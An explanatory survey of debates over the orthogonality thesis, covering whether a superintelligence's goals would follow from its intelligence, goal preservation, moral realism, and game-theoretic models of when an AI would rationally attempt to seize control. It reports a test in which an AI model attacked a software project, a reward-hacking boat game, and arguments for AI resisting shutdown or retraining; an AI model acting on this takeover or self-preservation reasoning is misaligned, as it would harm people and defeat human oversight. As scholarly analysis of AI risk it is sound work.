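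The last step concerns AIs that people could build, starting with human-level ones. A digital copy of a human mind would have that person's goals, and human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. Armstrong also points out that someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything, without becoming any less clever. A programmer could build a similar threat into an AI. A simple component would measure progress towards the goal G and threaten to erase the rest of the program if it made too little, so the system as a whole would pursue G.

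For superhuman AI, Armstrong imagines an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to, then choose the one that best serves G. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. So anyone who thinks superintelligences can have only certain goals must also think nobody could build an oracle, even though every superintelligence needs to predict the results of its own actions. That seems a lot to accept, but it is not absurd, because a superintelligence with values of its own might refuse to help, or lie.

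Armstrong describes two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligences that humans design. Large categories of goals might be impossible for these AIs to have, or they might all end up with one of a few goals. He thinks his arguments make the second very unlikely but are weaker against the first. They don't address a third possibility, that most superintelligences would share certain goals even though others were possible.

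### Training on arbitrary rewards

Machine learning offers more practical support. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each situation, and training makes the agent better at reaching situations with high numbers. The algorithm works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

Some researchers are trying to make a single agent that can pursue any reward function. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) describes the aim as training an agent without rewards or tasks, then having it perform well on whatever reward function it gets, with no further training. In principle this is easy. One could list all possible reward functions to some level of precision and work out the best behaviour for each in advance. Since no computer could do that for a realistic task, researchers need a more compact way to describe goals. One method uses the equation

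R(s) = φ(s) · z

- s is a situation.
- φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the situation.
- z is a list of weights, one for each of those numbers, and represents the task.
- R(s) is the reward, found by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results.

Suppose φ(s) describes a robot by its forward speed and the height of its body. The weights (1, 0) reward it for running forwards, (−1, 0) for running backwards, and (0, −1) for lying flat. The agent practises with many weights before anyone chooses a task. A researcher then shows it a few situations with their rewards, a standard calculation finds the weights that fit them best, and the agent starts work. If the method's assumptions hold, the agent will be close to optimal at every task the weights can express, including the opposite of each task, which has the same weights with their signs reversed.

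*Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024) used a related method, training agents on random reward functions. The agents could then guide a robot through a maze or operate a robotic arm in a kitchen scene without further training. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Touati and colleagues' agents performed unfamiliar tasks about 80% as well as leading methods trained specifically on each task.

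"Any reward function" needs qualifying, though. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) points out that a practical system has to treat some different reward functions as the same. Some goals also can't be put into a reward function. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that rewards can't represent goals that involve incomparable values, where an agent neither prefers one outcome to another nor considers them equally good. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) discusses examples of preferences that no reward can express using only the present situation and action.

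The bigger limitation, as with Legg and Hutter's measure, is that skill at earning a reward doesn't reveal what an agent wants. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, points out that several quite different motives would lead an AI to behave in ways that are rewarded in training. The robot experiments show that one learning system can become skilled at a huge range of tasks that people set. They provide less evidence about final goals, and none about agents that can think about ethics, which a robot in a maze can't do.

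### Exceptions

Armstrong says that the thesis "taken literally, is false". An agent won't stay efficient for long if it wants to be much less efficient, or if it wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes extremely complex goals, because an agent could hardly function if it took five planets' worth of material to write down its goal, or twenty years to check what the goal was.

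Yudkowsky also makes an exception for goals that require a particular way of thinking, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. These exceptions are rather contrived, and none makes it harder to build an AI that would harm people.

Miller and colleagues describe another exception. An agent normally has reason to keep its final goal, but it may do better by changing that goal if other agents can see the change and will treat the agent better as a result. One of their examples is a game between an AI and a person called Alice, in which the numbers are only for illustration.

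1. Alice decides whether to be nice or mean to a paperclip maximizer. If she is nice, it can make 100 paperclips. If she is mean, it can make only 30.
2. The AI promises to reward Alice for being nice, which would cost it 20 paperclips.
3. Once Alice has been nice, the AI has nothing to gain by paying. It would rather have 100 paperclips than 80.
4. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AI makes 30.
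5. Suppose that the AI had first changed its final goal, so that it now minded breaking a promise more than losing 20 paperclips, and had let Alice verify the change. She would be nice, and it would pay her and make 80.

The AI achieves its original goal better if it stops caring only about paperclips. An AI too simple to see this would keep its original goal, so in this situation an AI's goal depends on its level of intelligence.

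Changes like this can add up. In another example, a paperclip maximizer allies itself with a thumbtack maximizer, and each adopts the goal of making both. They meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they come to share its tastes. They agree, because under their mixed goal the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, and the former paperclip maximizer now wants no paperclips to exist. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could guard against this by making itself unwilling to accept any later change that was worse by its original goal. They also argue that if many evenly matched AIs were competing for survival and couldn't agree to limit the competition, the AIs might all end up with nearly the same goal, one suited to surviving.

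These examples refute the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal in *every* environment but, as Miller and colleagues say, not the claim that each combination is possible in *some* environment. People would most need an AI to care about them if it were far more powerful than anyone around it, but such an AI needn't care how others treat it, and so has no reason to change its goal for their sake.

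### The objection that intelligence and values develop together

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no real intelligence could separate knowledge from values. The two evolved together in animals because both helped them survive. A bitter taste both predicts that a berry may be poisonous and motivates the animal to spit it out. Values also filter what an animal pays attention to.

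Heylighen thinks that machines need such filters too, because of the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might matter. With about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, chess has 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible games. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world is far less tidy than chess. An AI that tried to judge every possible plan by its effect on paperclip production would never act. Language models avoid this problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible, and they absorb human values from the same writing. A language model asked to design a system that maximized paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

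Engineers need not repeat evolution, so how animals came to have both knowledge and values doesn't show what kinds of minds people can build. The frame problem is a better argument because it applies to every mind, but it shows only that a mind needs some way to pick out what is relevant, not that this way must be humane. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining 4 × 10^88 games, and whatever tends to win guides their search. A paperclip maximizer could similarly learn what tends to matter for making paperclips, including how people are likely to react.

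Heylighen's account of language models even fits the thesis quite well. If a model gets its values from what it reads and from human feedback, different texts and feedback could produce different values. Novels and histories are full of criminal plans, though Heylighen considers it highly unlikely that the training texts would include any.

Heylighen accepts that a misguided company could try to force a model to pursue a single goal, but expects this to make the model less creative and adaptable, and so less intelligent. This prediction is a real challenge to the claim that such agents are no harder to build, and researchers could test it. He also warns that AI agents that can copy themselves without human help could evolve values that conflict with human ones.

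*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay from April 2026, accepts that there could be a highly intelligent AI that wants only to make paperclips, but doubts that it would last. "Paperclip" is a human idea, and the AI would have to keep translating it into new terms as its understanding of physics changed, so it might lose to rivals that didn't have to do this. The essay expects competition to favour agents that value intelligence itself. It concedes that an AI with a silly goal might defeat all its rivals before competition could change the goal, but argues that staying in control would still take a great deal of intelligence. Even if the essay is right, people would be no safer, because an AI that wanted only to become more intelligent would have no more reason to spare them than one that wanted paperclips.

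### Correlation between intelligence and good conduct

Even if the thesis is true, intelligence and good conduct could go together closely in practice, and every superintelligence people ever build could be kind. Nearly all developers would prefer their AI not to kill anyone, and the companies best at making models capable may also be best at training them to behave well. More intelligent AIs would then tend to behave better, though intelligence wouldn't be the cause.

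Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. He adds in a footnote that some combinations of goal and intelligence may be hard to produce even if they are logically possible. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book likewise says that the thesis that any level of intelligence can go with any goal does not show how easy a particular goal is to instil, and that every training method makes some goals more likely than others. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that current methods favour strange and unintended goals, but they treat this as a separate claim from the thesis.

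Armstrong opens with examples of scientists, ranging from the humanitarian Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons programme and experimented on prisoners. He takes them as a hint that ethics doesn't depend strongly on intelligence. The examples show that a brilliant person can be cruel, but not whether brilliant people are crueller or kinder than others on average.

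## Whether moral understanding would change what an AI wants

People who expect a superintelligence to be good usually imagine a mind that thinks about ethics as well as about means to its goals. By definition, a superintelligence would be better than people at ethical reasoning, just as it would be at engineering. They hope that it would work out that killing people is wrong and then stop wanting to do it. Written out in full, the argument is:

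1. A superintelligence can reflect on its final goals and revise them.
2. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them.
3. A superintelligence would know these truths.
4. Knowing them would give it some motive to act on them.
5. That motive would prevail over its other motives.
6. The truths forbid harming humans.

Therefore, a superintelligence would not harm humans.

The conclusion follows from the six premises, but small doubts about each premise add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all six together about a 26% chance (0.8^6). If the argument failed, an AI might still be harmless because its developers might have given it good goals. The argument is attractive because, if sound, it means people would be safe even if the developers had not.

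Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, says the argument rests on three assumptions: reason can discover moral truths, humans would benefit if AIs applied those truths, and AIs that know them will act on them. Any of these could be true, but Hendrycks thinks it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all three.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon argue that the standard case for AI risk overlooks reflection. As they reconstruct it, the case has two premises, which are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". An AI needs general intelligence to escape human control, whereas the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence. If so, the premises together don't show that superintelligence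 threatens humanity's existence.

Müller and Cannon then try using one sense of "intelligence" throughout the argument. An AI with only instrumental intelligence might play chess superbly while knowing nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or its opponents' weaknesses. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. An AI that could defeat humanity would need the general's ability, and they see no reason why an AI with that ability would never question its final goal.

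Müller and Cannon give the example of "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. In the usual stories about AI risk, such a system realizes that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never concludes that winning by superior play is more honourable than bribery, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that the system would have the first kind of thought but not the second.

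If the AI has general intelligence instead, they see four ways in which it could keep a terrible goal, and say that all four conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström answers them one by one:

- **The AI can't reflect on its goals.** This contradicts the definition of superintelligence.
- **It can reflect but doesn't.** It would certainly think about its instrumental goals. How often it would examine its final goal is an open question, and may depend on its design.
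- **It reflects but never revises its final goal.** This is roughly what Häggström expects, apart from some special situations.
- **It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one.** This is impossible, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

Häggström also thinks that the Go example confuses being able to consider a thought with concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any thought that a human can, but greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. One of the thoughts that Müller and Cannon list is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. This is false for an AI that measures utility only in games of Go won, because the killing has zero utility if it doesn't affect the number of wins.

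That answer works only if "utility" means utility by the AI's own standard. If killing people is objectively bad, a superintelligence might recognize that, and Häggström accepts that this possibility needs separate treatment.

The human examples show that reflection can change a goal, but not that it must. The standard argument requires only a serious chance that reflection won't change an AI's goal. Its defenders can therefore use "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout, provided they can explain why an AI might think about ethics and still keep a harmful goal. Müller and Cannon themselves say they may be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating.

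### Goal preservation

The usual explanation is goal preservation, which Bostrom gave in 2003 as the reason for an agent to keep its current final goal. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer considering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and since it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

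The philosopher Leonard Dung reasons similarly in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). He accepts that such an AI could reconsider its goal, but says it would normally have no motive to change it.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips and see that ecosystems are worth more by some deeper measure. Häggström replied that the final goal of an AI that did this had never been to make paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier. He later concedes that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what is in dispute.

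Häggström also describes a case in which the AI does change its goal. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and reads its code. The captor will smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it comes across unless the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximizer agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal. Like the bargains that Miller and colleagues describe, this case shows that goal preservation has exceptions. But the maximizer changes its goal without any moral insight, and a captor that loved suffering could make the same kind of offer.

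Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rational agents don't have to preserve their goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping it doesn't violate this requirement.

Even if *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* is right that an AI could drop its goal without being irrational, the AI might keep it anyway. If it chooses actions by estimating how many paperclips will ever exist, it will reject changing its goal for the same reason it would reject blowing up a paperclip factory: both would lead to fewer paperclips. It also wouldn't be good news if AIs could rationally drop their goals, since a kind AI could then drop its kindness. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors says that an agent that believes an act is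 wrong might have a reason to avoid goal changes that would lead it to do that act later. So an AI that already cared about morality might have a better reason to keep its goals than a paperclip maximizer has.

### Systems with no explicit, fixed goal

Goal preservation is easiest to understand in an agent that has one goal and can state it. Language models have no final goal written into them, and any goals they have may be numerous and vague. Heylighen points out that their training texts express many different human goals and values, and that an agent with several goals has to make trade-offs.

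*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that self-preservation may help an agent achieve one of its final goals without serving its goals as a whole. Suppose an AI wants to finish a report and also wants to obey an engineer who is about to switch it off. Staying on would help it finish the report but would mean disobeying the engineer. Much the same applies to preserving goals. An AI that wanted both to make paperclips and to become a better judge of what matters would have a reason to protect its goals and also a reason to revise them.

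A moral argument could influence such an AI much as it influences people, by appealing to one of its values against another, but a bad argument could influence it too. Häggström thinks people are flexible about their goals, and easily influenced from outside, because they are confused about what their final goals are, if they have any. If an AI were equally unsure of its goals, one person might talk it into kindness and another into cruelty. It might also reflect until its goals were clear and consistent and then start to protect them, but nobody knows what those goals would be.

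Dung considers the objection that a superintelligence might revise its final goals, because people regularly revise theirs. Dung replies that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This seems a little too neat, since hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, although they still feel hungry. Dung also replies that even if human goals are more open to reason, training may set an AI's final goals by a process separate from its reasoning.

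In a picture Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström, an AI's goal may move among all possible goals as the AI reflects, until it settles on one. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could settle on almost any goal. If moral truth compels every intelligent mind, it could settle on only one. The number of stopping points could also fall between these extremes, with some good for people and some terrible. Developers would then have to work out which starting goals lead to the good ones.

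### An AI that has to learn its goal

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen uses the vagueness of goals such as making paperclips to argue that a superintelligence might become ethical without help from objective moral truths. He begins by asking whether a staple counts as a paperclip, or a paperclip only 20 nanometres long that can't hold paper, or an ordinary-looking one in a world with no paper and nobody to use it. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the paperclip maximizer is much less dangerous. Programmers couldn't answer every question like this in advance, so an AI with a complex goal would have to learn what its goal is.

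Petersen (2020) explains in *Machines learning values* that a system that judges one final value against another seems to need a further standard, which then looks like its real final goal. In the earlier paper, Petersen answers this problem by arguing that the standard can be coherence, or how well an agent's beliefs and aims fit together. Coherence is too formal to be a goal, but it can still rule goals out, such as a goal that both requires and forbids tiny paperclips.

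Coherence may not be enough to make an agent good, since there could perhaps be a perfectly coherent Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible. Petersen therefore adds several steps:

1. A coherent agent's plans have to fit with what its future selves will want. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. But she knows that she will be horrified when the day comes and try to cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. She is at war with herself.
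2. Software can copy itself and swap memories, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and another agent that carries on its project.
3. The same project also extends into the past, to the people who designed the AI. When it tries to work out its goal, it should therefore consider why they wanted paperclips, which was to hold paper together.
4. The designers' goals are connected with other people's goals in the same way. The AI ends up looking for a goal that is coherent with everyone's, and Petersen thinks this plausibly *is* ethical reasoning.

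The argument is weakest where it moves from the AI's future selves to its makers. An agent has a reason to care about what its future selves will want, because they have to finish its work, but its makers' wishes don't matter to it in the same way. People know that evolution shaped them to have children, and many choose not to have any. Similarly, an AI could understand exactly what its designers meant and want something else. It would follow their intentions only if it was still trying to find out and do what they wanted, and its developers would have to give it that motive.

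Petersen also admits that an AI might have a simple goal that it didn't need to learn. If a precise specification of a paperclip's alloy, shape and size were enough of a goal for a superintelligence, people would still be in serious trouble. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

### Whether there are moral truths and an AI would know them

Most other versions of the argument depend on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If moral realism is false, an AI could agree with everything people told it about harm and still not care. Häggström notes that "killing all humans has negative utility" could mean that the killing would break the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce the world's total pleasure minus suffering. A Go-playing AI could accept either claim and still care only about Go.

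Häggström had already considered moral realism as a possible weakness in the standard theory of AI goals in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). The 2021 reply uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for a combination of three claims: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. Häggström concedes that if all three are true, most of the case for goal preservation fails, and even a paperclip maximizer could be expected to give up paperclips. Häggström is sceptical of the combination but assigns it a probability above zero.

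Moral realism is a respectable view. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which Dung cites, 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards it, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

If moral realism is false, this argument for safety fails. Müller and Cannon suggest that people who warn about AI would then have to say that human extinction is bad only "in my ethics", with nothing more to discuss. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts moral realism himself, yet he discusses ethics almost every day. People can also have good reasons to stop a machine from killing them even if those reasons wouldn't persuade the machine.

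If there are moral truths, the best reason to think a superintelligence would know them is a comparison with mathematics. Nobody can see or touch the fact that there are infinitely many prime numbers, yet people worked it out with brains that evolved for survival and reproduction. An AI capable of taking over the world would presumably know it too. Perhaps people used the same general reasoning ability to conclude that slavery was wrong, and a much better reasoner would discover more moral truths. It would be odd for an AI that surpassed humans in every other subject to be very bad at ethics.

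But mathematicians can often expose a false claim by deriving a contradiction from it, whereas a false moral view may not contradict anything. If a coherent Caligula is possible, then reasoning can make a set of moral views consistent without making them true, and agents that start from different views may never agree. Realists can answer that thinking does more than remove contradictions. For example, most people can see that counting grains of sand is a poor use of a lifetime, even though spending a life that way involves no contradiction. Anyone who denies that people learn moral truths this way has to explain why so many people think they do.

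Moral understanding may also require experiences. People may know that pain is bad partly because they know what it feels like. An AI that felt nothing could study what people say about pain, but might miss what makes it bad. *Against Coercion* (2026), a defence of the realist argument, claims only a "decent chance" that humans and AI would agree if moral truths are real, because it is still unclear what those truths are and how anyone discovers them.

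### Whether moral and general learning go together

An AI that knew the moral truths might still not care about them. The philosopher Peter Railton offers one reason to think it would. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he proposes that the ability to learn about the world and the ability to respond to ethical considerations may have a common root. If so, developers couldn't easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its intelligence.

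Much of the evidence comes from small children, who learn by trusting and cooperating with the people around them. In their second year, they try to help strangers finish tasks without being promised a reward. At three or four, they resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Children have to learn what others want and believe to predict how people will behave, and they need the same knowledge to see what would hurt someone. Railton also points to psychopaths, who tend to be poor at controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves.

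Railton also draws evidence from informal polls of students in ethics lectures. Students considered a runaway trolley that was about to kill five workers. About 80% would divert it onto a side track where it would kill one person, but about 75% said one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. To test whether they just disliked the idea of using physical force, Railton asked about beckoning to a man so that he walked in front of the trolley, and 60% to 70% rejected that too. Students also said they would trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, but most said diverting the trolley would make no difference to their trust. Railton infers that people make moral judgements partly by asking what kind of person would do such a thing, using the same understanding of others that they use to predict behaviour. The polls were not controlled experiments, and Railton calls them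 only suggestive.

In a short summary of the 2024 paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, although much of the German population did. This seems to support a similar view. But many of the scientists who left Germany, including Albert Einstein, were Jewish, so they didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose the Nazis.

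Dung answers Railton mainly with Bostrom's earlier distinction between skill at ethical reasoning and motivation, arguing that a superintelligence could understand morality very well and not care about it. Dung adds that Railton claims only that the two kinds of learning may tend to develop together, not that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

This doesn't fully answer Railton, who is interested in both whether agents notice ethical considerations and how they respond to them. Toddlers understand when someone needs help, and they also want to help. A stronger objection is that an AI may not have to learn as children do. Children can't learn much without trusting and cooperating with others, whereas a language model can learn from the written results of human cooperation without cooperating with anyone. Railton acknowledges that manipulative people can do well for a long time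 by exploiting a trusting community, even if they would be bad at building one. An AI could exploit human communities in the same way, or cooperate with copies of itself rather than with people.

### The amoralist

Moral internalism is another possible link between knowledge and motivation. It is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. If this view is correct, a superintelligence that sincerely judged that it ought to spare people would have at least some motivation to do so.

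In the 2020 survey, Dung reports, 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism, the view that someone can sincerely make a moral judgement and have no motivation to act on it. Among all 1,429 philosophers who answered, the figures were 41% and 39%, according to PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*. The argument needs both realism and internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists (0.65 × 0.41) would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Surveys can't settle the matter, but the argument relies on a combination of views that most specialists don't accept.

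The standard test case is the amoralist, who understands morality well but doesn't care about it. For example, a professor might write excellent papers on why stealing is wrong, give students wise advice, and steal from them without reluctance. An externalist would say that the professor sincerely believes stealing is wrong but isn't moved by the belief. A strong internalist would say that the belief isn't sincere, and that perhaps by "wrong" the professor only means "what other people call wrong". Internalists usually accept that a professor could behave like this, but deny that the professor is making real moral judgements.

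Dung applies internalism to a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then, without hesitation, turns all humans into paperclips. Internalism allows for this outcome. It implies that the AI wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, but that would not prevent the killing.

This creates a problem for the argument as a whole. If knowing moral truths includes caring about them, intelligence may not be enough to know them, and if knowing them doesn't include caring, a superintelligence could know them and remain unmoved. Defenders of the argument might reply that an AI that surpassed humans at everything would surely be able to make sincere moral judgements. But the professor can already work out what a sincere person would say about any case, and getting even better at this need not make the professor care.

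Many internalists accept only a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. An AI might not be psychologically normal by human standards. Whether it would be practically rational depends on what "practically rational" means. Kant thought that more rational beings would have better moral insight and be more strongly motivated to act on it. Hume disagreed. Kantians can say that a paperclip maximizer isn't fully rational, however well it plans. They would then need to show that an AI that plans superbly would also be rational in Kant's sense.

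### Whether the moral motive would be strong enough

Even if moral knowledge always brings some motivation, other motives can be stronger. Tiredness, temptation or fear often leads people to do things they believe are wrong. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) includes this weakness of will among the ways human moral reasoning goes wrong. A superintelligence might instead always do what it thought best.

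That would protect people only if the AI gave morality enough weight when deciding what was best. An AI that wants paperclips more than it wants to be good could harm people without weakness of will, which means acting against one's own overall judgement. Suppose its moral motive for sparing people is as strong as its desire for a million paperclips, and killing everyone would let it make a billion. It could then kill everyone without going against its own judgement. Hendrycks notes that selfish motives often outweigh moral ones in people and that the same could be true of AIs. In July 2026, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, even though, when the institute asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

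The strength of an AI's moral motive may depend on its training. Hendrycks describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling and hitting the same three targets for points. It crashed into other boats, set itself on fire and never finished the course, but it got a high score. Becoming more skilled didn't correct its goal. But that system, unlike a superintelligence, couldn't think about what racing was for. Dung considers it an open question whether developers could train an AI to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems using almost any reward. If they couldn't, an AI capable enough to be dangerous could have only a limited range of goals.

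### Whether a correct morality would favour humans

The argument also assumes that the moral truths are good for people, and there is some reason to hope they are. Hendrycks cites the philosopher Peter Singer's account of moral progress, in which people gradually extended their concern from their own families and tribes to other nations and races. A wiser mind might extend that concern further. Most familiar moral codes also forbid killing innocent people.

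But the leading philosophical theories don't reliably protect humans from a powerful AI that follows them. Hendrycks considers three:

- **Utilitarianism** tells agents to maximize the total pleasure of all sentient beings. An AI might conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and that replacing them with AIs would produce more pleasure.
- **Kantian ethics** requires an AI to treat every being that can reason as an end and never merely as a means. It would not lie to people or kill them, but it might not care whether they flourished, and they could have poor lives in a world designed for AIs.
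- **John Rawls's theory** asks what society people would choose if they didn't know what position they would have in it. Rawls thought they would make sure that the worst-off lived well, which could be good for humans. But people who try this exercise rarely consider that they might turn out to be cows, and AIs might leave out humans in the same way. The economist John Harsanyi also argued that people in this position would choose the society with the highest average well-being, which leads back to a kind of utilitarianism.

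Bostrom argued that if pleasure is all that matters, a perfectly moral superintelligence should turn as much matter as it can into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the superintelligence would destroy them. As Häggström recounts, Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way, while almost all the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, would become hedonium. But the compromise is possible only if people can choose the AI's values, because a superintelligence that had to do whatever was morally best would have no reason to spare a whole galaxy.

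Some people respond that if it would be right for AI to replace humanity, nobody should resist. Dung thinks this is probably true. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate it, and they note that extinction might not involve harming anyone. Perhaps people should accept being replaced in that case, but the argument was supposed to show that a superintelligence wouldn't harm them.

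People might not be able to tell whether an AI's moral conclusions were right. *Against Coercion* says that an AI that followed objective moral truths would depart from human values wherever those values were mistaken, regardless of what its designers wanted. *Meta-ethics and AI* predicts that a superintelligence's ethics would differ from human ethics and says that humans might find it incomprehensible. If such an AI said that humanity ought to make way for something better, it might be right, mistaken or lying, and people who couldn't follow its reasoning would have no good way to tell which.

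## Whether self-interest would make an AI refrain

An AI that cared nothing for people might still leave them alone because harming them wouldn't serve its goal. People could be useful to it as trading partners, and they might win a fight or switch it off for starting one. The AI only has to recognize what serves its own goal, and a more intelligent AI should be better at that. The argument doesn't depend on moral truths or kind motives, so it applies to a paperclip maximizer as much as to any other agent.

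### When an attempt to take control pays

Suppose an AI scores outcomes by how well they serve its goal. Continuing to cooperate with people scores 10. Trying to seize control scores 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, because people then switch the AI off. If the chance of success is p, an attempt scores 100 × p on average, which is higher than the score for cooperating when p is above 10%.

If a successful attack is worth 100 to an AI and behaving well is worth 10, the AI's choice depends on its chance of success. At 5%, an attack is worth only 5, so the AI behaves well. At 15%, an attack is worth 15, so the AI attacks, though its goal hasn't changed. An AI that would never hurt anyone would also behave well at 5%, so good conduct by a weak AI is little evidence of how it would act if it were stronger.

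Now suppose cooperation is worth 95. The threshold rises to 95%, so even an AI with a 90% chance of winning does better by cooperating. But an AI with a 96% chance attacks, accepting a 4% risk of losing everything for an average gain of one unit.

The table shows how the threshold moves when other numbers change.

| Situation | Cooperating | Succeeding | Failing | An attempt pays if the chance of success is |
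|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gets little from cooperating | 10 | 100 | 0 | above 10% |
| The AI gets a lot from cooperating | 95 | 100 | 0 | above 95% |
| People will switch the AI off anyway | 0 | 100 | 0 | above 0% |
| Cooperation pays well, but control becomes ten times as valuable | 95 | 1,000 | 0 | above 9.5% |
| Cooperation is worth more than control | 110 | 100 | 0 | never high enough |
| The AI counts the harm done by taking control as a loss of 200 | 10 | −100 | 0 | never high enough |

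### Salib and Goldstein's game

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that current law leaves AIs with nothing to lose. The AI they have in mind has goals that conflict with people's, can reason about what people will do, and is moderately powerful, meaning that people can't reliably control it but it can't be sure of beating them.

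Such an AI is legally its maker's property. A company would rather run an AI that shares 80% of its goals than one that shares 40%, so it has a reason to delete or retrain the worse match. The AI can foresee this and already expects to lose everything, so threatening to punish it for rebelling achieves little.

Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game. For humans, "attacking" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

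| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the other side attacks, a side gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding off. If the other side holds off, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding off. So each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Any payoffs in the same order would give the same result.

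One remedy would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted or retrained without good reason. People would still make the AI work for them, but would treat it well enough that it preferred obeying to fighting. Salib and Goldstein think this is too fragile. The AI has to get more than 1,000 from obeying, and humans have to get more than the 3,000 they would have by leaving it alone. That is possible if the two sides have 5,000 to share, but not if they have 3,999. People also give something up for as long as they respect such a right, so the AI may expect them to withdraw it.

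Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. In their model, each side gains only 3 points per exchange, but exchanges can continue indefinitely unless one side attacks, which ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have won by attacking.

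The model leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if exchanges are worth 3 at first and each counts for 1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300. Trade beats attacking only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. A discount that small may be realistic if exchanges are seconds apart, but a small chance at each step that trade will break down has the same effect as a discount.

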